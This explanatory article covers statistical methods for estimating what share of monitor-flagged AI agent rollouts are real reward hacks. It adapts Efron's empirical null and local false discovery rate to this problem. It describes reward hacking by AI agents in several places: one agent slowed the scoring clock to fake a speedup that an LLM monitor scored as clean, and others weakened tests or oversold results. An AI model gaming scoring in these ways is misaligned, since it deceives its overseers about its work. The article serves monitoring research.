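# Estimating the share of true reward hacks among flagged rollouts without labels

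## What does a count of flagged rollouts leave unknown?

An AI model reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing what the task asks. Developers and outside evaluators look for this with monitors, which are automated systems that read records of the model's work and flag suspicious cases. Some flagged cases are real reward hacks and some are false alarms. Unless someone checks every case, the number of real hacks has to be estimated statistically. Geneticists and astronomers, who also work with long lists of unchecked candidates, have studied versions of this problem for more than twenty years.

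A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task, including its actions and output. In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a rollout in which the task was to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. The agent replaced the clock the scoring script would read with one running at a thousandth of the true speed, so that the code would look a thousand times faster than it was. A rollout like this, which earns reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task, is called a reward hack.

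A monitor gives each rollout a suspicion score, and rollouts whose scores pass a chosen threshold are flagged. METR's monitors were large language models (LLMs) prompted for a number from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes the same arrangement in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Its staff could not feasibly read every transcript, so several LLM reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases whose average reached 5.

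The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the rollout with the slowed clock a score of 0 and found only legitimate optimisation in it. Any threshold above zero would have left it unflagged.

Monitors also raise false alarms, often on a much larger scale. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni, Cui and colleagues (2026) searched 2,499 rollouts of a small coding agent using deliberately broad rules for things like suspicious shell commands and edits to test files. The rules flagged 546 rollouts, and LLM judges confirmed 31 of them (5.7%) as hacking attempts. Many of the false alarms were ordinary programming, such as reading a project's history to find out when a bug appeared or adding a new test alongside a fix.

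### Three numbers behind one count

A count such as "546 flagged" leaves three quantities unknown. A developer who wants to know how often the model cheats needs the prevalence, which is the fraction of all rollouts, flagged or not, that are reward hacks. A team deciding whether to spend a week reading the flagged rollouts needs the true-hack share, which is the fraction of flagged rollouts that are reward hacks. Someone deciding whether to remove a particular rollout from a data set needs the probability that it is a hack, given its score.

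In the FrogNano data, judges confirmed 5.7% of the flagged rollouts as true hacks, or 1.2% of all rollouts. Even if every verdict was right, 1.2% is a lower bound on the share of rollouts with an attempted hack, because the judges did not review the 1,953 rollouts that the rules did not flag.

The link between prevalence and true-hack share is simple arithmetic, and it surprises people anyway. Take a monitor that flags 90% of reward hacks (its detection rate) and 5% of honest rollouts (its false-alarm rate), and run it on 10,000 rollouts. At a prevalence of 1% there are 100 hacks and 9,900 honest rollouts. The monitor flags 90 of the hacks and 495 of the honest rollouts, so 90 of its 585 flags are real, about 15%. At a prevalence of 10% it flags 900 hacks and 450 honest rollouts, and the share rises to 67%. The monitor is exactly as good as before. In general, with prevalence π, detection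 rate d and false-alarm rate f,

true-hack share = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When hacks are rare, even a small fraction of honest rollouts, wrongly flagged, can outnumber the real hacks. Psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, gives an example with 8% prevalence, 90% detection and 10% false alarms, where only 44% of flags are true. The 8% is the rate of malicious queries by users, which the benchmark uses as the closest proxy for misbehaviour by models.

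Measured prevalences vary widely, even for one model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often (30% or more) on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function. With the monitor from the example above, about 11% of flagged runs would be true hacks on HCAST and about 89% on RE-Bench, so a share estimated on one suite can't be applied to the other.

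Low rates seem more typical when nothing invites cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 coding rollouts under a neutral prompt. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers related misbehaviour in real use. Its LLM judges found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions in a public data set and severe overselling of results in 1.8%. At rates like these, any monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise more false alarms than there are real cases.

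An evaluator who has only the count can't determine how many flags are true hacks, because different combinations of true and false flags can add up to the same total. Every row below produces 585 flags from 10,000 rollouts.

| Reward hacks among 10,000 rollouts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real hacks among the 585 flags | True-hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |
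| 100 | 90% | 5.0% | 90 | 15% |
| 500 | 90% | 1.4% | 450 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.9% | 500 | 85% |

If the detection and false-alarm rates are known, the count can be used to solve for the prevalence of reward hacks and then for the share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks, but measuring those rates takes labelled rollouts. Using rates measured for another monitor is risky. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs as monitors and found miss rates from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), and both error rates varied with the type of misbehaviour and the wording of the prompt.

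Even if the share were known, it would not give the probability that a particular flagged rollout is a hack, because it is an average over flags with different scores. Suppose that in the table's 15% row, 100 of the flagged rollouts have the top score and 70 of those are hacks. The other 485 flags then contain the remaining 20 hacks. The probability of a hack is 70% for a rollout with the top score and about 4% for any other, so the overall 15% is far off for both groups.

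### Why not just label them?

People can read the flagged rollouts and label the hacks. METR did this for o3 because it found that both of its search methods had a "very high false-positive rate". The work is slow because, while the model states its plan outright in some hacks, recognising others takes familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. The problem is worst for unsupervised monitors such as Hodoscope, which use no labelled examples or preset categories of misbehaviour and so leave no labels for calculating error rates.

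The MALT data set (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) gives an idea of how much work labelling takes and what it produces. METR released it in October 2025 after finding that it had no ground truth for testing its own monitors. The data set holds 10,919 rollouts by 21 models on 403 tasks. To find reward hacks, METR searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classification. People reviewed every reward hack before it was added. This process produced 103 examples of unprompted reward hacks. Contractors and staff also confirmed 1,014 rollouts as benign.

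Another 8,229 rollouts are labelled "benign" only because METR neither detected nor induced any bad behaviour in them. Based on the reviewed set, METR expects 6% of these labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 rollouts, nearly five times the number of confirmed reward hacks. Some of these may not be reward hacks, since MALT also labels other behaviour, such as giving up early. METR also warns that the frequency of labels in MALT doesn't show how common each behaviour is, because the searches favoured certain tasks and runs.

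METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed rollouts. The best, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96, so a randomly chosen reward hack outscored a randomly chosen benign rollout about 96% of the time. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, roughly the fraction of runs that METR's staff had time to review during an evaluation, the best monitor caught 87% of reward hacks. The arithmetic above assumes 90% detection, which is slightly better than anything METR measured. The estimates are imprecise because the test set contained so few hacks, and o4-mini's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89. Most of the monitors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10.

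The share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks depends on how common hacks are, so the 87% alone does not determine it. On MALT's own mix of 103 hacks and 1,014 benign rollouts, about 64% of the rollouts flagged by a monitor with those rates would be true hacks. If only 1% of rollouts were hacks, the share would be 15%. A benchmark that collects hacks on purpose therefore makes flags look far more trustworthy than they will be in ordinary use.

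Labels also depend on what counts as a hack. In one set of METR's runs, agents wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest when there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it is not clearly cheating. MALT likewise labels attempts, whether or not they succeed. Whether failed attempts count can determine the estimate. Sordoni and colleagues report that their test set-up blocked every hacking attempt, though they describe one case in their appendix as effective. The true-hack share among their flags is 5.7% if attempts count, but zero or close to it if only rollouts that earned reward by hacking count. They add that about five of their verdicts on weakened tests lie near the line between manipulation and an honest wrong fix, which is a large number relative to only 31 confirmed cases.

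A label's reliability seems to depend heavily on what the labeller sees. In an experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), an LLM judged a small sample of rollouts using the task description, the transcript and the reported outcome. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest rollouts, which is worse than guessing. Jiang and colleagues gave their LLM judge much more, including the original and final tests, the final files and the results of running them. In an LLM-assisted audit of 305 rollouts, human auditors agreed with the final labels 97% of the time. But the prompts in that study openly permitted shortcuts, which may have made the hacks easier to spot.

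Even there, a first screen sent only some rollouts to the judge, and a later audit of the rest led to 8,413 more positives, about a quarter of the final total. Most were failed attempts, which had been assumed safe to skip.

### The missing number

Statisticians usually measure the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. The false discovery proportion is that share in one data set, so it equals one minus the true-hack share, or 85% in the 15% row of the table. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated data sets, such as many fresh batches of rollouts by the same model on the same tasks.

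The difference between the false discovery rate and the actual share of false flags in a batch matters most when the batch is small. At 1% prevalence, a batch of 200 independent rollouts has about a 13% chance of containing no reward hacks, in which case every flag is false. Another batch might contain five hacks, and a third or more of its flags could be real. The false discovery rate is the same for both because it describes the procedure, but the evaluator wants to know the share of false flags in their own batch. In large batches of independent rollouts, the two numbers are nearly equal.

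A count of flagged rollouts doesn't show how many are real hacks. But the monitor has produced thousands of scores, and a flag records only which side of the threshold a score fell on. If the scores of honest rollouts follow a regular pattern, real hacks might show up as departures from it, which could make it possible to estimate their number without labelling any cases. Two statistical tools rest on this idea. The empirical null is an estimate, made from the scores themselves, of how the scores of honest rollouts are distributed. The local false discovery rate is the estimated probability that a rollout with exactly a given score is a false alarm.

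## How can unlabelled scores yield an estimate of the true-hack share?

An evaluator can estimate how many flagged rollouts are true hacks by comparing the number of high scores with the number that honest rollouts alone would produce. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) illustrates the idea with a prostate cancer study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 patients and 50 healthy men. A statistical test compared the two groups on each gene. Efron converted each result to a z-value, a score rescaled so that genes that behave the same in both groups should follow a standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

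Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. If ordinary genes follow the normal curve, about 2.68 should fall in that range. So about 2.68 of the 17, or 16%, are probably false alarms, and the others probably behave differently in cancer patients.

Efron got this estimate without checking any genes. He also didn't need to know how cancer-related genes score, because he could count the 17. But he did need the 2.68, which comes from the normal curve, so if that curve describes ordinary genes badly, the 16% is wrong too.

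### The two-groups model

The calculation rests on the two-groups model, which treats the scores as a mixture from two groups. For a monitor, honest rollouts are the null group (the cases with nothing to find) and reward hacks are the non-null group. Let p0 be the fraction of rollouts that are honest, and p1 = 1 − p0 the fraction that are hacks, which is the prevalence. Let f0 be the curve of honest scores and f1 the curve of hack scores, each scaled so that the area under it between two scores is the fraction of that group in between. The curve for all rollouts together is

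f(z) = p0·f0(z) + p1·f1(z).

Now take N rollouts and a narrow range of scores, of width Δ, around some score z. About N·Δ·f(z) rollouts fall in that range, and N·Δ·p0·f0(z) of them are honest. Dividing the honest rollouts by all the rollouts gives the local false discovery rate:

local rate at z = p0·f0(z) / f(z).

Efron's 2.68 is N·Δ·p0·f0(z) for the prostate genes, with N = 6,033, Δ = 0.2 and p0 estimated at 0.93.

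A threshold flags every score from some value c upwards, so the true-hack share needs the same ratio over the whole upper end of the scale. Let A0(c) be the fraction of honest rollouts that score c or more, and A(c) the fraction of all rollouts that do. Then

tail-area rate at c = p0·A0(c) / A(c),

true-hack share = 1 − p0·A0(c) / A(c).

*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) counts 28 genes in the prostate data with z-values of 3.3 or more, and expects 2.71 of them to be ordinary genes. The tail-area false discovery rate is 2.71/28, or 9.7%, so about 90% of the 28 should be real discoveries.

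This is the previous section's formula for the true-hack share in another form, because A0(c) is the monitor's false-alarm rate. The detection rate is no longer needed, because it only helped predict how many rollouts the monitor would flag, and the evaluator can count those. The two remaining unknowns are the false-alarm rate and p0, and the exact value of p0 hardly matters when hacks are rare. Efron designed his methods for cases where p0 is at least 0.9. In those cases, setting p0 to 1 overstates the number of false alarms by at most 11%, so the estimated share is slightly too low.

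Adding up the local rates of all the flagged rollouts gives the expected number of false alarms among them, so the tail-area rate is the average of those local rates. The true-hack share is one minus that average. In the prostate data, 25 genes had z-values of −3.39 or below. Their tail-area rate was 10.5%, but the local rate fell from 20% for a gene at −3.39 to 1% for one at −4.4.

f0 only has to describe the average curve for honest rollouts across tasks, even if some tasks produce higher honest scores than others.

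### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

The best-known method of this kind, which predates the local rate, is a rule for choosing the threshold that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995. The analyst picks a limit for the false discovery rate, such as 10%. For each possible threshold, the analyst calculates the number of null cases expected beyond it, with p0 set to 1, and divides this by the number of cases found there. The rule selects the most lenient threshold at which this ratio is within the limit. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the scores are independent and the null distribution is correct, the false discovery rate of the selected cases does not exceed the limit.

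The ratio is the tail-area rate from the two-groups model. An evaluator with a fixed threshold uses the same formula in reverse, solving for the rate. On the prostate data, the rule with a 10% limit selects 60 genes, while Efron reports the 51 with a local rate of 20% or less. He admits that the 20% cutoff is subjective. Under it, each reported gene is at least four times as likely to be real as not.

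### What a probability means for a rollout that already happened

The local false discovery rate can give a finished rollout a 20% chance of being a false alarm, even though the rollout either is a hack or is not. Efron's version does this by treating the truth about each case as a random draw, as Bayesian statisticians do. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) shows that this assumption is unnecessary. It defines the local rate for a fixed set of cases as the relative frequency of null cases, here honest rollouts, at each score. If we know only that some rollout in the batch scored exactly 3, the local rate at 3 is the probability that this rollout is honest.

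Defined this way, the local rate is calibrated, so about a quarter of the cases with a local rate of 25% are false alarms. The more common q-value isn't calibrated for single cases. A case's q-value is roughly the tail-area rate with the threshold set at that case's score, so it averages in all the stronger cases. Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 cases, 150 of them real, and found that about half of the cases with a q-value near 25% were false alarms.

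They also show that if wrongly discarding an honest rollout is λ times as bad as keeping a hack, the best rule based on each score alone is to discard rollouts whose local rate is at most 1/(1 + λ). Efron's 20% cutoff corresponds to λ = 4.

The local rate doesn't account for anything the evaluator knows about a rollout beyond its score. Efron gives a formula for including that knowledge. In a data set where 10% of cases are real, a local rate of 40% falls to 6.9% for a case that had an even chance of being real before anyone looked at its score. This matters for monitors because hacking rates differ so much between task suites, as METR found with o3. If an evaluator pools an easily hacked suite with a clean one, the local rate will be too high for flags from the first and too low for flags from the second.

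### A monitor with 10,000 rollouts

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the null distribution. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 rollouts, 97% of them honest and 3% hacks. The honest rollouts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2, written N(0, 1.2²). The hacks' scores follow N(4, 1). The evaluator flags every rollout that scores 3 or more.

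The monitor flags rollouts that score at least 3. These include 0.62% of the 9,700 honest rollouts, or 60 false alarms, and 84% of the 300 hacks, or 252 rollouts. In total it flags about 313 rollouts, and the true-hack share is 81%.

The evaluator sees only the scores and the 313 flags. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows that p0 is 0.97. If the evaluator also assumes that honest scores follow the standard normal curve, the expected number of false alarms is 0.135% of the 9,700 honest rollouts, or 13, and the estimated true-hack share is 96%. Statisticians call a null distribution that is fixed in advance a theoretical null. With the correct null, N(0, 1.2²), the expected number of false alarms is 60 and the estimate is 81%. Its standard deviation is only 20% larger, but it puts 4.6 times as many honest rollouts above the threshold.

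The error is worse for single rollouts near the threshold.

| Score | Local rate with the correct null | Local rate with the theoretical null |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 66% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 30% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 9% | 1% |
| 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.02% |

With the theoretical null, a rollout scoring exactly 3 just meets Efron's 20% cutoff, but two out of three such rollouts are honest. An evaluator with the correct null could raise the threshold to 3.7, where the true local rate is about 20%. That would leave 195 flags, 95% of them true hacks, but would miss another 67 hacks.

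The Benjamini-Hochberg rule does not protect against a wrong null. With a 5% limit and the theoretical null, it would set the threshold at about 2.94 and select about 325 rollouts. About 69 of them, or 21%, would be false alarms.

### From raw scores to a smooth curve

Efron's free R package, locfdr, carries out the whole calculation. *locfdr Vignette* (Efron, Turnbull and Narasimhan, 2015) documents the steps. The user supplies z-values, preferably for well over 200 cases. The program sorts them into bins, fits a smooth curve to the counts, estimates the null distribution and divides that estimate by the fitted curve.

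Scores from a standard statistical test are easy to convert to z-values because theory gives the distribution of null scores. The z-value is the point on the standard normal curve that has the same fraction of the distribution below it as the fraction of null scores expected below the observed score. Monitor scores have no such theory. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacks, the monitor is an LLM prompted to give a percentage from 0 to 100. Most honest rollouts should get low percentages, so their scores would cluster near zero instead of forming a bell curve.

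One common remedy is to convert the percentage to log-odds, which stretches both ends of the scale. A score of 50% becomes 0, and 99% becomes 4.6. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% become infinite, so the evaluator has to move them inwards first. Efron and colleagues also suggest shifting and rescaling the scores if the centre of the histogram is far from mean 0 and variance 1.

Stretching the scale without reordering the scores doesn't change any rollout's true local rate, because it changes f0 and f in the same proportion. But it does affect whether a normal curve fits the honest scores. Ranking all the scores in the batch and assigning each rank its place on the normal curve guarantees a bell shape, but it destroys the information needed for the estimate. The hacks then fill the upper end of a curve that looks like honest scores alone.

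By default, locfdr divides the z-scale into about 120 bins and counts the cases in each. Small counts are erratic, so a calculation from a single bin, like the one for the 17 prostate genes, gives only a rough answer. The program therefore fits a smooth curve through all the bins with Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts. It treats the count in each bin as random around an expected value of N·Δ·f(z), and models the logarithm of that value as a flexible function of z, which in the 2008 paper is a polynomial of degree seven. A polynomial of degree two would force f to be a normal curve, and the higher-degree terms let it follow the extra cases at the ends. For the 17 genes, smoothing raised the estimated local rate from 16% to 24%.

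The evaluator needs this smooth curve only for the local rate. For the true-hack share above a fixed threshold, the evaluator can count the flagged rollouts directly and has to estimate only how many of them are honest.

### Estimating the null from the centre

In the prostate data, the central peak of the histogram matches the standard normal curve well. Efron found in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) that in other datasets it often doesn't. His example is a study of 1,391 HIV patients that tested whether any of six drugs caused mutations at any of 74 sites in the virus's genome. Each of the 444 drug-site pairs had a z-value, with negative values meaning more mutations. The central peak followed N(−0.35, 1.20²).

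This seemingly small difference changes the conclusion about some pairs. In the bin around z = −3, the smooth curve gives 6.37 cases. The theoretical null predicts 0.62 null cases there, a local rate of 0.097, while the fitted null predicts 3.90, a local rate of 0.612. (Efron left p0 out of this calculation, and including his later estimate of 0.88 would lower the 0.612 to about 0.54.) The pairs in that bin therefore look very likely to be real under the theoretical null, but more likely false than not under the fitted one. Over the whole data set, 53 pairs have a local rate below 10% with the theoretical null, and 35 with the fitted one.

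Efron calls the fitted curve an empirical null. Fitting it relies on his zero assumption, that nearly all the scores near the centre come from null cases. If that holds, the evaluator can estimate f0 from the shape of the central peak and extend the fitted curve outwards to predict how many null cases lie in the tail. The evaluator needs this assumption, or some other restriction on f0, because the scores alone can't determine how to divide f between the two groups.

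Only the centre of the scores is used because the hacks widen the overall spread. In the invented example, the standard deviation of all 10,000 scores is about 1.38. A normal curve with that width and the overall mean would predict 176 false alarms above the threshold instead of 60, and the estimated share of true hacks would fall to 44%. Measures of width that ignore extreme values help less than one might expect. For the drug data, Efron tried half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles and got 1.47, well above the 1.20 he obtained from the peak.

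Real effects could explain part of the extra width when a peak is wider than the theoretical null. Efron calculated how much they could distort the peak if all the null cases followed the standard normal curve exactly. If 10% of cases were real effects, they could shift the centre by at most 0.07 and raise the apparent width to at most 1.04. Reaching the 1.20 in the drug data would take nearly 30%. So if real effects are rare, a clearly wider peak means that the null cases are more spread out than the theoretical null. Efron suspected that the extra spread came from unmeasured differences between patients, such as age or earlier treatment.

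There are two standard ways to fit the peak. The first, central matching, works because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola. It fits a parabola, b0 + b1·z + b2·z², to the logarithm of f near its peak. The curvature gives the width of the null, σ0 = 1/√(−2·b2), and the slope term gives its centre, δ0 = b1·σ0². The peak's height gives p0, because a normal curve of known width has a known height, and any shortfall from that height must be the missing fraction p1.

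For the invented monitor, the logarithm of f near zero is almost exactly −1.132 − 0.347·z². The curvature gives σ0 = 1/√0.694 = 1.20. A full normal curve of that width would have a log height of −1.101 at zero. The fitted value, −1.132, is 0.031 lower, so p0 is e^−0.031, or 0.97. We can therefore estimate both the distribution of honest scores and the share of hacks from the scores near zero, where there are practically no hacks.

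The second method, truncated maximum likelihood, applies the zero assumption literally, assuming that an interval around the centre, such as −2 to 2, contains only null cases. It then finds the centre and width of the normal curve that make the scores inside the interval most probable, allowing for the curve being cut off at both ends. It estimates p0 by dividing the fraction of all scores inside the interval by the fraction of the fitted curve's area inside it.

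In the invented example, about 8,780 of the 10,000 scores fall between −2 and 2. A normal curve with width 1.2 has 90.4% of its area there, so the estimate of p0 is 0.878/0.904 = 0.971. This is slightly too high because about seven hacks also have scores in that interval and are counted as honest.

Efron found that central matching adapts better when the null is far from standard, but that its estimates can vary a lot, especially of the centre. Maximum likelihood, the default in locfdr, is usually more stable but depends strongly on the choice of interval.

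The estimate of p0 can be wrong if the null is wrong. Suppose the evaluator keeps the theoretical null in the monitor example and estimates p0 from the scores between −1.5 and 1.5. Under that null, 86.6% of scores should fall in this range, but only 76.5% do, because the honest scores are more spread out than the null assumes. The estimate of p0 is then 0.88, which implies that 12% of rollouts are hacks, four times the true prevalence. The estimated true-hack share stays at about 96%. Both estimates are too high, which makes the model look worse than it is.

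In the locfdr manual, Efron and colleagues tested the program's default settings on 2,000 simulated cases, 200 of which were real effects. Maximum likelihood gave a null of N(0.06, 1.01²), close to the true N(0, 1), and put the share of null cases (p0) at 0.93 instead of 0.90. The program found 110 cases with a local false discovery rate below 20%, and four of these were false alarms. Real effects therefore made up 96.4% of the 110, close to the estimate of 96.1%. But the 20% cutoff caught only 106 of the 200 real effects.

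### Doing without the normal curve

That simulation had normal null scores by design. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) fits an empirical null of N(0.01, 1.33²) to gene data, and this null matches the data far better than the theoretical one. But the paper also notes that real null distributions often have heavier tails than a normal curve, so they produce more extreme scores than the central peak would suggest.

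This matters because the method fits the null at the centre and uses it in the tail, where it counts any honest rollouts beyond the number predicted as hacks. Suppose that 1% of the honest rollouts in the monitor example scored 3 or more, instead of 0.62%, while the central peak looked the same. Then 97 of the 349 flags would be false alarms, and the true-hack share would be 72%. The fitted curve would still predict 60 false alarms, so the estimated share would rise from 81% to 83%.

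*Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (Xiang, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal curve with the weaker assumption that null scores are symmetric around zero. The left half of the histogram then mirrors the null cases on the right. To estimate the local rate at 3, the evaluator divides the histogram's height at −3 by its height at 3. To estimate the true-hack share, the evaluator only needs to count the scores at −3 or below. The monitor example should have about 60 such scores, the same as the number of false alarms above the threshold. The count would still be right if the honest scores had heavy tails, provided that both tails were equally heavy.

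Any hacks with very low scores would add to the count on the left, so on average the method errs only towards overstating the false alarms. Xiang and colleagues tried it on HIV drug-resistance data, where a separate data set showed which findings were real. They divided the findings into thirds by strength, and the mirror estimates roughly followed the rise in false alarms from the strongest third to the weakest. The method needs scores that extend equally far on both sides of a known centre, and there is no obvious reason to expect such scores from a monitor that only measures degrees of suspicion.

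### The price in precision

Even when its assumptions hold, the empirical null makes the estimates less precise. Efron measured this loss of precision by simulating 250 data sets of 1,500 independent cases each. In each data set, 90% of the cases were null and followed N(0, 1), and 10% were real, centred on 3 with a variance of 2. He then recorded how much the estimated rates varied across the data sets. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the rate.

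| z | True local rate | Local rate, theoretical null | Local rate, empirical null | Tail-area rate, theoretical null | Tail-area rate, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38% | 9% | 16% | 5% | 23% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 8% | 25% | 6% | 32% |
| 3.5 | 3% | 10% | 38% | 7% | 42% |

Efron's cutoff for reporting a case, a local rate of 20%, lies between the first two rows. At that rate, the empirical null makes the error in the local rate two to three times larger. An estimate of 20% could then be off by about 5 points either way, which Efron calls "uncomfortably variable". Nearly all of the extra error comes from estimating the centre and width of the null. Knowing p0 and f exactly would reduce it by less than 1%.

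The true-hack share depends on the tail-area rate, and the empirical null makes the errors in that rate about five times larger. These errors are percentages of the false alarms, not of the share, so they affect the share less. The threshold in the monitor example is 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of the honest scores, so the 23% error in the first row should be roughly right. With 1,500 rollouts, the false discovery rate of 19% would be uncertain by about 4 points, and so would the share of 81%. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so with 10,000 rollouts the uncertainty falls below 2 points. The theoretical null would give a more stable estimate of 96%, but that is 15 points too high.

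Efron also simulated null cases that followed N(0, 1.12²), a milder version of the monitor example. Central matching estimated the null well, giving an average width of 1.14. Using the theoretical null led to far too many reported cases, including some with negative scores, even though all the real effects were centred on 3.

The estimates of p0 have a bias that more data won't remove. In the simulation with 10% real cases, the true p0 was 0.90, but central matching gave an average of 0.924 and maximum likelihood gave 0.933, because both methods counted real cases with scores near zero as null. This bias has little effect on the true-hack share, since it raises the expected number of false alarms by less than 4%. But an evaluator who wanted the prevalence would report 7.6% or 6.7% instead of 10%, missing a quarter to a third of the hacks. The bias grows when more hacks get scores like those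 of honest rollouts, as with the slowed clock that o4-mini scored 0.

These error figures also assume that the real cases are reasonably well behaved. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) examines how precisely the centre of the null can be known when the fraction of non-null cases is unknown and their true values could be anything, still assuming independent scores with normal noise. A good point estimate of the centre is still possible, and with few or no non-null cases its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of scores.

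A guarantee about that error is much harder to get. A confidence interval that is valid for any fraction of non-null cases shrinks at best as n^(−1/4), even if the width of the null is known and every case is null. If the width is also unknown, as it is for a monitor, the interval can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8). Going from 10,000 rollouts to a million would make the best estimate of the centre up to ten times more accurate, but would shorten the guaranteed interval by a factor of at most 1.8.

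## When do the scores fail to determine the answer?

The estimates in the last section depend on assumptions about how honest rollouts score. Without such assumptions, the scores can't determine the true-hack share, however many rollouts the evaluator collects. The proof takes two lines. Start from the two-groups model and move a fraction a of the hacks' curve into the null:

f = p0·f0 + p1·f1

f = (p0·f0 + a·p1·f1) + (1 − a)·p1·f1.

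The bracketed term is a valid null group of size p0 + a·p1, and the curve of all the scores is unchanged. Statisticians call such a model unidentified because different answers produce exactly the same data.

In the example with 10,000 rollouts, 313 score 3 or more, of which 60 are honest and 252 are hacks (figures are rounded). If a third of the 300 hacks are relabelled as honest, the scores don't change, but 84 of the relabelled rollouts are above the threshold. False alarms therefore rise from 60 to 144, and the true-hack share falls from 81% to 54%. For a rollout that scores exactly 4, the local false discovery rate rises from 9% to 40%. The same scores would give a share of 0% if all the hacks were relabelled as honest, and 100% if every flagged honest rollout were relabelled as a hack.

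The relabelled version is plausible. In it, the monitor consistently misreads about 100 honest rollouts, so honest scores form a bell curve with a small bump near 4. Sordoni and colleagues found many false alarms with a common cause, such as agents reading a project's history for legitimate reasons. A cluster of such false alarms looks the same in the scores as a cluster of hacks.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

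Requiring the null to be a normal curve rules out the bump but leaves more than one possible answer. In the monitor example, a standard normal curve containing 8,083 honest rollouts fits under the histogram at every score. The other 1,917 rollouts, or 19%, would then be hacks. Of the flagged rollouts, 11 would be false alarms and about 97% would be true hacks.

An evaluator can reject that reading if they know that hacks are rare, say at most 10% of rollouts. They can also reject it if they accept the zero assumption, because under that reading about 14% of the rollouts that score 1 are hacks. If the null is normal and some interval around the centre contains no hacks, the shape of the histogram inside the interval determines the centre, width and size of the honest group, which leaves only one answer.

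The table gives the range of answers that would fit the example if the evaluator had unlimited rollouts.

| Assumed about honest scores | Assumed about hacks | True-hack shares that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0–100% |
| Symmetric around 0 | Nothing | 81–100% |
| Normal, centred on 0 | Nothing | 81–100% |
| Normal, centred on 0 | At most 10% of rollouts | 81–90% |
| Normal | None near the centre | 81% |

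The last row doesn't require hacks to be rare. In practice, though, some hacks will score near the centre, and the fewer hacks there are, the less these can distort the estimate.

### How far hacks can distort the centre

The table below gives all the figures from Efron's calculation of how far non-null cases can distort the central peak. He assumed that each non-null case has its own true value plus the same standard normal noise as the null cases, and looked for the true values that would distort the peak most. The last column, derived from his widths, gives the extra area under the widened curve beyond 2.5, which is roughly how much the fitted null would overstate the false alarms there.

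| Non-null cases | Largest apparent width | Largest shift of the centre | Extra area beyond 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 0.03 | 15% |
| 10% | 1.04 | 0.07 | 31% |
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.15 | 96% |
| 30% | 1.22 | 0.27 | 226% |

When 10% of cases are non-null, the widening raises the expected number of false alarms by up to a third. When 30% are non-null, it can more than triple that number, which would make the estimated share of true hacks far too low.

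The fitted null is distorted most when every non-null case has the same modest effect, about 1.5 standard deviations. Cases with much larger effects rarely score near the centre, so they hardly change the peak. With a monitor's scores, blatant hacks therefore distort the fitted null much less than hacks that score as mildly suspicious.

Efron restricts his method to data in which p0 is at least 0.90 because large-scale testing is usually meant to pick out a small percentage of cases for further study. The bounds show that within this limit, the centre and width of the peak stay close to those of the null. Evaluators of AI models can't count on real effects being rare the way geneticists often can, since METR found o3 hacking in 30% or more of its runs on RE-Bench.

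### One histogram, two opposite answers

The scores can leave the answer undetermined even when the null is normal and at most 10% of rollouts are hacks. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) constructs a histogram that shows this. It uses two normal curves centred on 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 1.26, each containing 9,000 rollouts. The histogram follows the higher curve at every score and contains 10,000 rollouts in total. Either curve could therefore be the null, with the remaining 1,000 rollouts being hacks.

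If the narrow curve is the null, the 1,000 hacks are the surplus in the tails, beyond about 1.1 on either side. Of the 78 rollouts that score 3 or more, 12 are honest, so the true-hack share is 84%. If the wide curve is the null, the 1,000 hacks are the surplus in the middle, and all 78 flagged rollouts are honest, so the share is zero. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no statistical procedure that uses only the scores can tell them apart. The zero assumption selects the first case without any evidence from the scores.

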